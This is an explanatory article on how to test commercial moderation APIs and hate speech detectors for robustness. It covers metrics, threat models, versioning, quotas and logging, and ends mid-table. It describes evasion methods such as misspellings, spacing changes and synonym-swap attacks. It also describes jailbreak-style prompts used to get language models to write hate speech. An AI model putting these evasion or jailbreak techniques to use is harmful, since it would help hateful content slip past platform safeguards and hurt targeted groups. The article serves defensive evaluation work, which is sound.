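# Testing the robustness of commercial content-moderation APIs and hate speech detectors

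## What hate speech detectors do and what a robustness test measures

A hate speech detector is a program that decides whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, a nationality or a sexual orientation. Social networks and news sites run detectors over what their users post, because users write far more than any staff could read. Anyone can download some detectors as finished models, and companies offer others as moderation APIs, which take text or images over the internet and return scores or labels for kinds of harmful content. A robustness test measures how well a detector works on hateful text that someone has deliberately altered to evade it but that people can still recognize as hateful.

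Platforms rely on automated moderation more than they used to. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) describe it as a permanent feature of online platforms that spread quickly when the 2020 pandemic cut the number of human moderators. Meta is testing moderation tools built on large language models and plans to use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

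### From text to score

A detector first splits a text into words, fragments of words or short runs of characters. It converts these units into numbers and combines them using weights that its developers fitted to examples people had labelled. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm.

Categories differ between vendors. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists thirteen, and defines hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on grounds such as race, religion, disability or caste. Abuse of other groups, such as chess players (the guide's example), counts as harassment. Perspective, a free API from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, scores several attributes, including insult, threat and identity attack. The main attribute is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable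 comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common swear word to a few harmless sentences, and the toxicity scores of four of them rose from 0.06 or less to between 0.68 and 0.85. Toxicity covers much more than hate, so a tester who uses it to measure hate will count some plain swearing as hate.

The same score can mean different things in different detectors. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 is a prediction that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious remark that readers disagree about. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text contains content in a given category.

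### From score to decision

The threshold is the score above which a text is flagged, and the right setting depends on whether the operator would rather flag some harmless texts or miss some hateful ones. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, shipped its Perspective plug-in with a default threshold of 0.8. A reply on the GitHub page of Detoxify, a downloadable detector, suggests starting at 0.7 and says the choice will vary with the use. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag next to each score. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds behind the flags, and it advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions.

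A flag can lead to different outcomes. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, rank it lower or send it to human reviewers. Publishers have used Perspective to warn commenters, help moderators review comments or let readers filter what they see. An altered post that is sent to a reviewer instead of being deleted may still be removed, but one that scores below every threshold stays up until somebody complains. A test that records only whether a post was flagged cannot distinguish these cases.

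### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a detector with a fixed threshold processes 1,000 comments, 100 of them hateful. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not hateful (900) | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

A false positive is an acceptable comment that the detector flags, and a platform that acts on it over-moderates. A false negative is a hateful comment that the detector fails to flag, which leads to under-moderation. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are hateful, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

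F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 comments would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much less informative when hate is rare. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 94%, but one that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

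Published F1 scores are not always comparable, because researchers compute them in more than one way. The 0.73 above is the F1 for the hateful class. Many papers instead report a macro-average, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. In the table, the detector's F1 for the non-hateful class is 0.97, so its macro-average on the same set of comments is 0.85.

Precision also depends on the proportion of comments that are hateful. If only 10 of the 1,000 comments were hateful and the detector erred at the same rates, it would flag 8 hateful comments and 44 acceptable ones, and precision would drop to 0.15. Test sets tend to contain a high proportion of hateful text. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on 7,838 machine-generated texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to how many wrongful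 flags a detector would produce in a comment section where hate is rare.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* put the share of removals that were mistaken in December 2024 at one to two in ten, or a precision of roughly 80 to 90% across all kinds of content. Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, among other steps, and reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged the tradeoff in advance, saying "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation Policies*.

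### Accuracy is not robustness

Researchers, and vendors that publish results, normally calculate these measures on clean text, meaning text that no attack has altered. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that its model scored 0.790 for hate on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. The evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024, and the document contains no figures for deliberately altered text.

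A detector can be highly accurate on clean text and still have no resistance to alteration. In the following invented example, two detectors process the 1,000 comments from before, and then an attack alters all 100 hateful ones. Detector B is the one from the first table.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments flagged when clean | 90 | 80 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 30 | 40 |
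| F1 on clean text | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Hateful comments still flagged after the attack | 18 | 56 |
| Share of the originally flagged hateful comments that escape | 80% | 30% |

Detector A is better on every clean-text measure, so it would rank above Detector B on an ordinary leaderboard. But B flags three times as much as A when users try to evade detection. This can happen if A depends on the exact spelling of certain words while B uses patterns that still match after a small change.

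A detector can score higher on clean text without being more robust to attack. Shen and colleagues compared eight detectors on clean text, and the downloadable model TweetHate had the highest macro-averaged F1, at 0.864 against 0.821 for Perspective. They then attacked both, along with OpenAI's moderation service, by altering 120 hateful texts that all three had flagged. Under the most effective of five attacks, TweetHate missed 97.5% of the texts and Perspective missed 96.6%.

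### What the tester assumes

Outside testers of a commercial service nearly always have only black-box access. They can send text and read the output, but they cannot see the model's weights, training data or code. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change will do the most damage. A black-box attacker has to rely on rules of thumb or repeated trial and error.

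The tester acts as an imagined adversary, and a threat model specifies what that adversary wants, knows and can do. In Shen and colleagues' threat model, the adversary wants to automatically generate hate speech that a platform's detector will not flag, and sees only the detector's label and scores. Gröndahl and colleagues describe an adversary who controls the whole text but must preserve its hateful meaning, because otherwise the adversary could evade detection trivially by removing the hateful content.

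Tests that let the attacker see the detector's scores may exaggerate what an ordinary user could do. A person posting on a social network generally learns only whether the post stays up, while a score shows after each attempt whether the last change helped. The tests don't exaggerate what somebody could do with their own account on the same API, who would also see the scores. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that altering text does nothing against methods that look at how a user behaves, so a platform that uses such methods may still catch a user who gets past the detector.

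Under this threat model, an attack succeeds if the detector flagged the text before it was altered but not afterwards, and people still read the altered text as hateful towards the same group. A lower score meets the first condition only if it falls below the threshold for flagging. When Gröndahl and colleagues tried an older alteration on Perspective, one sentence's score fell from 0.98 to 0.79, which is low enough to escape Coral's default threshold of 0.8 but not a threshold of 0.7. Testing the second condition requires asking people, which most early studies did not do. Gröndahl and colleagues used no human subjects and instead cited psychological research on how people read jumbled words to argue that their misspellings stayed legible.

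### The studies of 2017 and 2018

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective soon after its launch. Its developers had trained it on millions of comments, each rated by a panel of ten people, and the New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its human moderators. On 24 February 2017 the researchers took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and re-entered them with small changes to the spelling, punctuation or spacing of the offending words. Toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers also negated the phrases, so that each one denied the insult, but these scores stayed at 65–84%. With nine phrases changed by hand, the study showed that evasion was possible but did not estimate how often it would succeed.

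In a larger study in 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven detectors from four research papers and ran six automated attacks on each. When they trained the different designs on the same data, F1 scores on unaltered text were within 0.07 of each other for every dataset. The attacks affected the designs differently. A model that looks up whole words treats an altered word as unknown and loses the evidence it carried, whereas a model that counts short runs of characters keeps part of it. Under an attack that combined changed word boundaries with added harmless text, one word-based model dropped from an F1 of 0.79 to 0.00, while a simple character-based one dropped only from 0.75 to 0.52. The comparison is not quite fair, because both character-based models were tested on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Perspective, which Google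 had updated by then. With the 2017 alterations, the nine phrases now scored 0.38 to 0.94, but the new combined attack brought every one below 0.40, the upper limit of Perspective's label for comments unlikely to be toxic.

### Why single-system tests did not help buyers

Neither study was much help to a publisher choosing a detector. Hosseini and colleagues tested only one product. Gröndahl and colleagues made a proper comparison, but of research models, and they tested Perspective on only nine sentences. Separate papers on separate products would not have helped either. If one paper reports that product X misses 60% of hateful texts and another that product Y misses 30%, Y may be more robust, or its testers may have used a weaker attack, a lower threshold or cruder texts that were harder to disguise.

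Even the results for a single product can be hard to reconcile. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 study, but Gröndahl and colleagues had found that it scored the 2017 alterations much higher than before. Both findings could be right, because the 2026 paper concentrates on negated insults, and a model can get better at handling misspellings without getting better at handling the word "not".

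A buyer needs a panel, a set of detectors that one study tests on the same texts and against the same attacks at about the same time. Some buyers need one soon, because Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Every publisher still relying on it has to pick a replacement, and Jigsaw says it will not directly support the move.

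## Choosing the systems and recording their versions

### How HateBench chose its panel

A useful selection contains detectors that people use and whose outputs measure the same thing. Shen and colleagues searched the English-language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for "hate" and "hate speech detectors" and found 62 detectors. Seven of them accounted for 97% of the group's 98,861 downloads in one month.

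The researchers then read how the developers of those seven models defined hate. The researchers had labelled their test texts using the United Nations definition, which covers attacks on people, and pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. They kept the four models whose definitions matched, which were LFTW, TweetHate, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain. They rejected the other three because two had definitions that did not clearly refer to identity groups and one had no published definition. The four they kept made up 86% of all the downloads, and LFTW, from Meta, made up two thirds. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since a platform can download a model once and run it on millions of posts.

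Shen and colleagues added four more by hand: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and two versions of Detoxify called Original and Unbiased. They describe all four as commercial, but their table lists both versions of Detoxify as open source, so the panel had two commercial services and six downloadable models. Their finding that commercial APIs were among the better performers on clean text holds for Perspective and for OpenAI's service, which had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.852, but not for Detoxify Unbiased, which had the lowest score of the eight, at 0.730.

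The panel was also less varied than it looks. Unitary trained Detoxify on comments that Jigsaw had published for competitions, and gave it the same attributes as Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. If one attack defeats Perspective and both versions of Detoxify, the cause may be a weakness in the shared training data, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors in general than if three unrelated detectors had failed.

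Shen and colleagues attacked only three of their eight detectors, so the other five have no robustness results. They chose TweetHate and OpenAI's detector because these had the highest F1 scores, and Perspective because it was widely used. A tester who can attack only three systems would probably learn more by choosing three different designs than by choosing the top scorers on clean text.

HateBench included no guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content breaks a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues discuss two, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, as possible replacements for Perspective. A panel put together now should include at least one guard model.

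### The main systems in December 2026

HateBench tested OpenAI's text-moderation model, which OpenAI has since replaced with omni-moderation. The new model is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for text-moderation, six months after the company announced its retirement.

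Microsoft sells a moderation service called Azure AI Content Safety. The hate category in a March 2025 version of Microsoft's *Harm categories* includes personal appearance, body size, harassment and bullying, as well as race and sexual orientation. Azure rates severity in each category from 0 to 7, according to *Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation.

Amazon and Google also sell text classifiers through their cloud services, and each has a category close to hate. Before adding either classifier to a panel, a tester should confirm that it is still available and check how the vendor currently defines that category.

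| System | Provider and access | Output | Category closest to hate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw (Google), free API | Score from 0 to 1 for each attribute | Identity attack: negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity | Closes on 31 December; no new users since February |
| text-moderation | OpenAI, free API | Score from 0 to 1 and a flag for each category | Hate based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar grounds | Shut down in October 2025 |
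| omni-moderation | OpenAI, free API | As above, plus the type of input each score applies to | As above, in text only | In service |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft, cloud API | Severity from 0 to 7 for each category | Hate and fairness, including appearance and bullying | In service |
| Amazon Comprehend | Amazon, paid API | Score from 0 to 1 for each label | Hate speech | Confirm with Amazon |
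| Cloud Natural Language | Google, paid API | Score from 0 to 1 for each category | Derogatory | Confirm with Google |
| Detoxify | Unitary, download | Score from 0 to 1 for each attribute | Identity attack, as in Perspective | Downloadable |
| LFTW, TweetHate | Meta and TweetNLP, download | Hate or not hate | Abusive or discriminatory speech about a group | Downloadable |
| HSBERT, BERT-HateXplain | Academic and company researchers, download | One of three labels: hate, offensive or neutral | Hate | Downloadable |
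| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Meta and Google, download | Verdict on whether a text breaks a policy | Whatever the policy prompt contains | Downloadable |

### What each score covers

The systems in the table do not all measure the same thing, so a tester has to decide which output counts as "hate" for each one. For Perspective and Detoxify, Shen and colleagues used the identity attack score rather than the better-known toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues found that other researchers were often less careful. Some acknowledge that identity attack is only a stand-in for hate, but others study hate speech or political incivility using the toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. The difference can be large. In one study they cite, which compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

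This kind of mismatch distorts tests on attacked text as well as tests on clean text. Suppose an attack replaces a swear word in a hateful sentence. The toxicity score may fall because the sentence is less rude, although it is just as hateful. A tester who treated toxicity as hate would record a successful evasion, even though the detector had correctly measured the drop in toxicity.

Labels cause a similar problem. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain sort texts into hate, offensive and neutral, and Shen and colleagues counted only the first label as hate. Under that rule, an altered text that moved from "hate" to "offensive" would count as having evaded detection, though a platform might remove texts with either label. OpenAI's service also returns an overall flag, and a text that loses its hate flag can keep the overall one if it still counts as harassment. Researchers who want to know whether a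 platform would have caught the text should report the overall flag too.

Azure's output needs separate treatment because it measures severity, whereas OpenAI's scores express confidence. When an Azure rating falls, Azure may still classify the text as hateful but rate it as milder. A drop from 6 to 2 on Azure is therefore not equivalent to a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 on OpenAI's service, even if both cross a threshold.

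The user of a guard model writes the definition of hate into a policy prompt and sends it with each text, so a tester can give several guard models the same definition. But this also makes the prompt part of the detector, so two studies that use Llama Guard with different prompts have in effect tested different systems. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people keep track of prompt versions no more carefully than they did model versions.

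#### Images, languages and long texts

Omni-moderation accepts images, but its hate category covers only text. An image sent without text always gets a hate score of 0, so a missed hateful image isn't evidence about robustness either way. Azure does scan images for hate, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. If a tester sent the same hateful memes to both services, Azure would very likely catch more of them, but the difference would reflect the products' coverage rather than their resistance to alteration.

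Counting only eligible samples prevents this mistake if the tester judges eligibility by the hate category, since an image with a hate score of 0 was never flagged for hate and so isn't eligible. The rule is less reliable with the overall flag, because OpenAI's model does check images for violence and might flag a hateful image for that reason. A tester could then mistake a change in the violence score for a failure to detect hate.

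Perspective supports 18 languages and Detoxify seven, but a detector may work poorly in a language it supports. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. HateBench used only English, so its results do not apply to a publisher with Hindi-speaking readers.

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. HateBench's texts averaged 66 words, which would usually fit, but those from one language model, Dolly2, averaged 107 words, and many of these were probably too long. The simplest precaution is to use texts short enough for every detector in the panel to process in full.

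### When the detector changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without letting users stay on an earlier version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said the announcements could not cover every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe how one team used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark.

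If a tester had scored the clean prompts before that update and the altered versions after it, roughly half of the flagged prompts would have seemed to evade detection even if the attack had done nothing. The tester can avoid this by scoring each clean text again just before or after its altered version. It also helps to send a small set of unaltered control texts every few hours, because any change in their scores must come from the detector.

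Many published results depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen were critiques, and they sorted the other 223 by purpose:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to evaluate or compare against | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

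Of these papers, 140 used Perspective to measure something else rather than testing it, and few of their readers can tell which version produced the scores. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran the HateBench experiments and could not establish whether Perspective had changed since the original study. Their attack results on the original texts differed from the published ones by about one percentage point on average, which suggests that Perspective had not changed much for texts of that kind.

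#### Snapshots

Using a dated snapshot partly solves the problem of models changing behind an API. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists two names for the current model: the alias "omni-moderation-latest", which OpenAI can point to a new model at any time, and a snapshot dated 26 September 2024. Becker and colleagues used the snapshot, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only the alias. OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and that developers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate. So far the page lists only one dated version of omni-moderation, but a study that records just the alias will become ambiguous as soon as OpenAI adds another.

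Leaving out the model name is even riskier. After omni-moderation launched, a user reported in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that requests without a model name returned the old model's scores, although the documentation listed the new model as the default. A tester who relied on the default could have published the old model's results as the new model's.

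Researchers can use a snapshot only until the vendor shuts it down. The "latest" and "stable" aliases for text-moderation both pointed to a numbered version, 007, and OpenAI shut down all three names on the same day. Omni-moderation was not on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements in November 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable.

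Downloadable models do not disappear in this way, but their developers update them. Becker and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.811 for Detoxify Unbiased on the HateBench texts, up from 0.730 in the original study, and attributed the increase to updates to the model. They had also chosen new thresholds for every detector, which could explain some or all of the gain. If both teams had published a hash of the model file (a short code that changes whenever the file does), readers could check whether the model was the same.

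### What remains after Perspective closes

Shen and colleagues attacked text-moderation, Perspective and TweetHate. Text-moderation is no longer available, and once Perspective closes, TweetHate will be the only one of the three still available to attack. New users already cannot test Perspective, because Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive holds record identifiers, scores and query details, but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some social network posts may no longer be available. With the archive, a researcher can still apply a different threshold to old results, or run a new detector on the same texts and compare it with Perspective.

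Researchers cannot use the archive to test a new attack, because an attack produces texts that nobody has scored before, and most attacks use the detector's response to one change to select the next. After the closure, researchers will be able to reanalyse saved results from earlier attacks but not rerun those attacks.

Results from a local imitation of Perspective should not be reported as results for Perspective, because the two can have quite different weaknesses even when they agree on nearly all ordinary text. Shen and colleagues trained an imitation on Perspective's outputs, and it gave the same label as Perspective for 95.5% of test texts. But when they altered hateful texts until the imitation missed 99.2% of them, Perspective missed only 47.1% of the same texts. A test on the imitation would have made Perspective look about twice as easy to evade by this method as it was.

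Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the annotation guidelines for its training data. With the models, researchers could run new attacks on Perspective after the service ends. Without them, a study that starts in 2027 would have to build its panel from other systems and could use Perspective only as a historical comparison on clean text.

### Quotas and running time

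Moderation APIs limit how much each account can send. In their rerun, Becker and colleagues could send one request per second to Perspective and 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute to OpenAI. These limits matter little for a clean test of a few thousand texts, but attacks can need hundreds of queries per text.

TextFooler, the most effective attack in HateBench, replaces influential words with others of similar meaning. It averaged 329 queries per text against Perspective, so attacking 120 texts would take about 39,600 queries. The OpenAI figures below assume 90 tokens per text, based roughly on HateBench's average of 66 words.

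| Limit | Time for 39,600 queries |
|---|---|
| Perspective, one request per second | 11 hours |
| OpenAI, 10,000 tokens per minute | 6 hours |
| OpenAI free tier, 5,000 requests per day | 8 days |
| OpenAI tier 1, 10,000 requests per day | 4 days |

The daily cap is the tightest limit on a free OpenAI account. A tester can get around much of it by sending several texts in one request, as Becker and colleagues did with batches of up to 32. With full batches, 39,600 texts would need only about 1,240 requests, well below the daily cap, and the token limit would bring the time back to about six hours. The actual reduction will be smaller because TextFooler's later queries depend on earlier results. Most of its queries, however, test which words matter, and a tester can batch those because they don't depend on each other's results.

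A complete study that runs all five HateBench attacks on 120 texts would take 39 hours at one request per second, because together the attacks used an average of 1,172 queries per text against Perspective. The times reported in HateBench work out to more than eight requests per second, so Shen and colleagues must have had a higher quota. At that speed, the TextFooler run would take about 76 minutes instead of 11 hours.

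Slow access tempts testers to use small samples, and 120 texts is already few for comparing detectors whose results are close. It also spreads a test over days, during which the vendor may update the model, so control texts are more important than in a test that takes an afternoon.

### Testing a platform's own filter

An API test measures a classifier on its own. On a platform, the classifier works alongside blocklists, account checks and settings that users choose, so the test results may differ a good deal from what users experience. Most platforms are hard to test directly because researchers would have to show hateful posts to real people.

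For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) considered 43 large platforms. They looked for a way to keep test messages out of public view and for configurable moderation tools, preferably ones that used machine learning. Only Reddit and Twitch, a live-streaming service, qualified. They chose Twitch because its filter, AutoMod, has more settings and gives a reason for each message it blocks.

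The researchers created their own streams, which nobody else watched, and ran three automated accounts on each. One account posted messages, another recorded which messages appeared in the chat, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages that AutoMod held back. They set AutoMod's hate filters to the strictest level and sent over 107,000 comments from four existing datasets. Across these and further experiments, they recorded results for about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

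| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Texts written to fool classifiers | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly implicit hate | 7% | 98% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts with implicit hate | 6% | 97% |
| All four | | 22% | 84% |

The overall figure of 22% depends on the mix of datasets, and two of the four consist largely of hate expressed through stereotypes or insinuation, so it does not estimate how much hate gets through on Twitch as a whole. The SBIC result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers counted a comment as hateful only when it had the highest possible offensiveness rating, and AutoMod still missed four in five. Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven downloadable language models, which caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages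 in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%.

AutoMod appears to depend heavily on slurs to detect hate. When slurs replaced the group names in 110 hateful comments it had missed, it caught every one. It also flagged 98.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive words in educational or empowering ways, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. At a lower filter setting, it still flagged 89.5% of them.

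A detector that misses most unaltered hateful text leaves few samples for a robustness test, because an attack can only be tested on messages the detector normally catches. With a recall of 22%, only 220 of 1,000 hateful messages would be usable. For their robustness test, Shukla and colleagues used 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod caught every time when unaltered. They applied six kinds of small alteration, and under some of them the share caught fell to 4%. AutoMod still caught nearly all altered versions of a few very common slurs, so the average doesn't show how much better it handles some terms than others.

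The study also faced problems that do not arise with an API. Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice from AutoMod. Most of these contained particular slurs, and the researchers concluded that a separate Twitch system had probably removed them before AutoMod processed them. The share of messages that disappeared was 1.5% for misogyny and 54.8% for hate about sex, sexuality and gender. If the researchers had recorded only what appeared in the chat, they would have attributed these removals to AutoMod.

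Twitch also repeatedly banned the test accounts, even though they kept to its rate limits, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Posting hateful messages broke Twitch's terms of service, so a study of this kind carries legal risks that a test through a moderation API usually does not. Testing on the platform itself is still worthwhile when the goal is to learn what its users will see. An API test is more informative for a publisher choosing which detector to buy, because it shows the scores and applies the same conditions to every product.

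### What to log for every call

Hartmann and colleagues advise anyone saving Perspective scores to record the date of the query, the threshold and, where possible, the API version. An attack test needs a fuller record, because a later reader has to be able to tell a successful attack from a changed model, a truncated text or a failed request. For every call, the tester should log:

- the date and time, including the time zone
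- the service, the type of account and its quota
- the exact model name in the request, and the model name in the response if there is one
- for a downloadable model, the software version and a hash of the model file
- for a guard model, the full policy prompt and all generation settings
- the exact text sent, after any cleaning by the tester's own software, with its length in characters
- the language setting and the type of input
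- an identifier for the clean text, the name of the attack and the number of the query within that attack
- the complete response, with the scores and flags for every category
- the threshold for hate and the resulting decision
- any error, timeout or retry, so that nobody later counts a failed call as an unflagged text
- for a platform's filter, every moderation setting and whether the message appeared, was held back or disappeared

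## Building and labelling the test texts

A robustness test needs hateful texts to alter in ways that might evade detection, and harmless texts to measure how often each detector flags acceptable speech. Testers can collect posts from platforms, write short sentences that each test one of a detector's abilities, or have language models generate the text. With any of these methods, someone then has to decide which texts are hateful.

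### Where the texts come from

Collected posts most closely match what a platform's detector has to process. For their sample of human writing, Shen and colleagues used Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that 11,143 paid online workers had labelled. Such collections can be lopsided. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) that one person wrote most of the racist examples in a well-known set of tweets.

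Developers also train detectors on public collections, so a test may contain text that a detector was trained on. The original version of Detoxify had an F1 of 0.898 on the Wikipedia comments it was trained on and 0.737 on test comments from the same source. Outsiders usually cannot check which texts the vendor of a closed service used for training.

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) consists of 3,728 short, purpose-written cases grouped into 29 functional tests, 18 hateful and 11 non-hateful. Each test targets a single ability, such as recognising a threat or detecting hate phrased as a question. Many cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so a tester can compare scores for sentences that differ only in that name. The non-hateful tests use wording similar to the hateful ones. Some negate a hateful statement, some quote one to condemn it, and others direct abuse at an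 object. A detector that flags these is probably reacting to individual words.

HateCheck can show what kinds of mistakes a detector makes, but not how often they would occur on a real site, because the number of cases in each test doesn't reflect how common such posts are. Some of its hateful cases also contain altered spellings, and a tester should leave these out of a clean set. The cases are public, so vendors can train on them. OpenAI's older model had an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, and Shen and colleagues suggest that some of the HateCheck cases may have been in the model's training data.

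Testers can generate text cheaply, including text about groups that collected datasets barely cover, such as refugees. The content and style of this text depend heavily on the model and the prompts, as in HateBenchSet, the dataset behind HateBench.

### How HateBenchSet was made

Shen and colleagues took six prompts from earlier research on toxicity in ChatGPT, three asking for something negative about a group and three for something neutral or positive. They used each prompt for 34 identity groups, sent the requests to six language models, and repeated each one three times. They also sent every request in three forms: on its own, and inside each of two longer prompts meant to get round the model's safety training. That gave 6 × 34 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 11,016 outputs.

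Three of the researchers labelled the outputs. Two of them read each output, and the third read those on which the first two disagreed. They kept the majority label. They then removed 3,178 outputs labelled "not applicable", the label for refusals, which left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 non-hateful texts.

The two longer prompts, which both instructed the model to swear constantly, account for 3,301 (91%) of the hateful texts in HateBenchSet. A detector that is sensitive to swearing will therefore do better on these texts than on politely worded hate.

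The same models can no longer be used to produce a similar set. In Becker and colleagues' 2026 rerun, GPT-4 produced no hateful texts, compared with 321 in the original, and GPT-3.5 produced 455, down from 1,079. Two newer OpenAI models also produced none, while Mistral-Instruct, a downloadable model, produced 1,253. A tester who generates hateful text today will therefore get most of it from models with weak safeguards.

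The original annotators had excluded 703 outputs from OPT, an older model from Meta, as not applicable, but the rerun had only 24 such exclusions. Becker and colleagues could not find out why, because the published dataset omits those outputs. Researchers should also publish the outputs they exclude.

### How far the annotators agreed

Simple percentage agreement can be misleading, because two people who label nearly everything "not hateful" will agree most of the time even if they never agree on a hateful text. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

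α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is the share of paired labels that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled the same labels at random among the texts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each calls half the texts hateful, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If each calls only a tenth hateful, chance would produce disagreement on about 18%, so the same 90% agreement gives an alpha of only 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

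The overall alpha for HateBenchSet was 0.846, but it varied widely with the model that had written the text:

| Source model | Alpha | Hateful | Non-hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.961 | 321 | 726 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.951 | 1,079 | 422 |
| Vicuna | 0.930 | 703 | 440 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.910 | 677 | 820 |
| Dolly2 | 0.714 | 551 | 966 |
| OPT | 0.610 | 310 | 823 |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. The alpha for OPT's texts was below 0.667. These texts must have been harder to judge, because an unusual mix of labels can't explain the low alpha. GPT-4's outputs had nearly the same mix and the highest alpha of all.

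If annotators mislabel a harmless text as hateful, and a detector flags the original but not the attacked version, the tester will record a successful evasion even though the detector's second decision was correct. Using only texts on which all annotators agree reduces this risk, but it also removes borderline texts, so it tends to make detectors look more accurate than they are.

Even agreed labels can be wrong. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts with agreed labels where they could, then reread a sample of those that commercial services had apparently misclassified. Of the sampled texts that were supposedly missed hate speech, they judged that between 7% and 12%, depending on the service, weren't hateful.

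### Scores on clean text

Shen and colleagues report these macro-averaged F1 scores for the eight detectors on unaltered text. The last column gives the scores on comments from Measuring Hate Speech.

| Detector | All HateBenchSet | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human-written |
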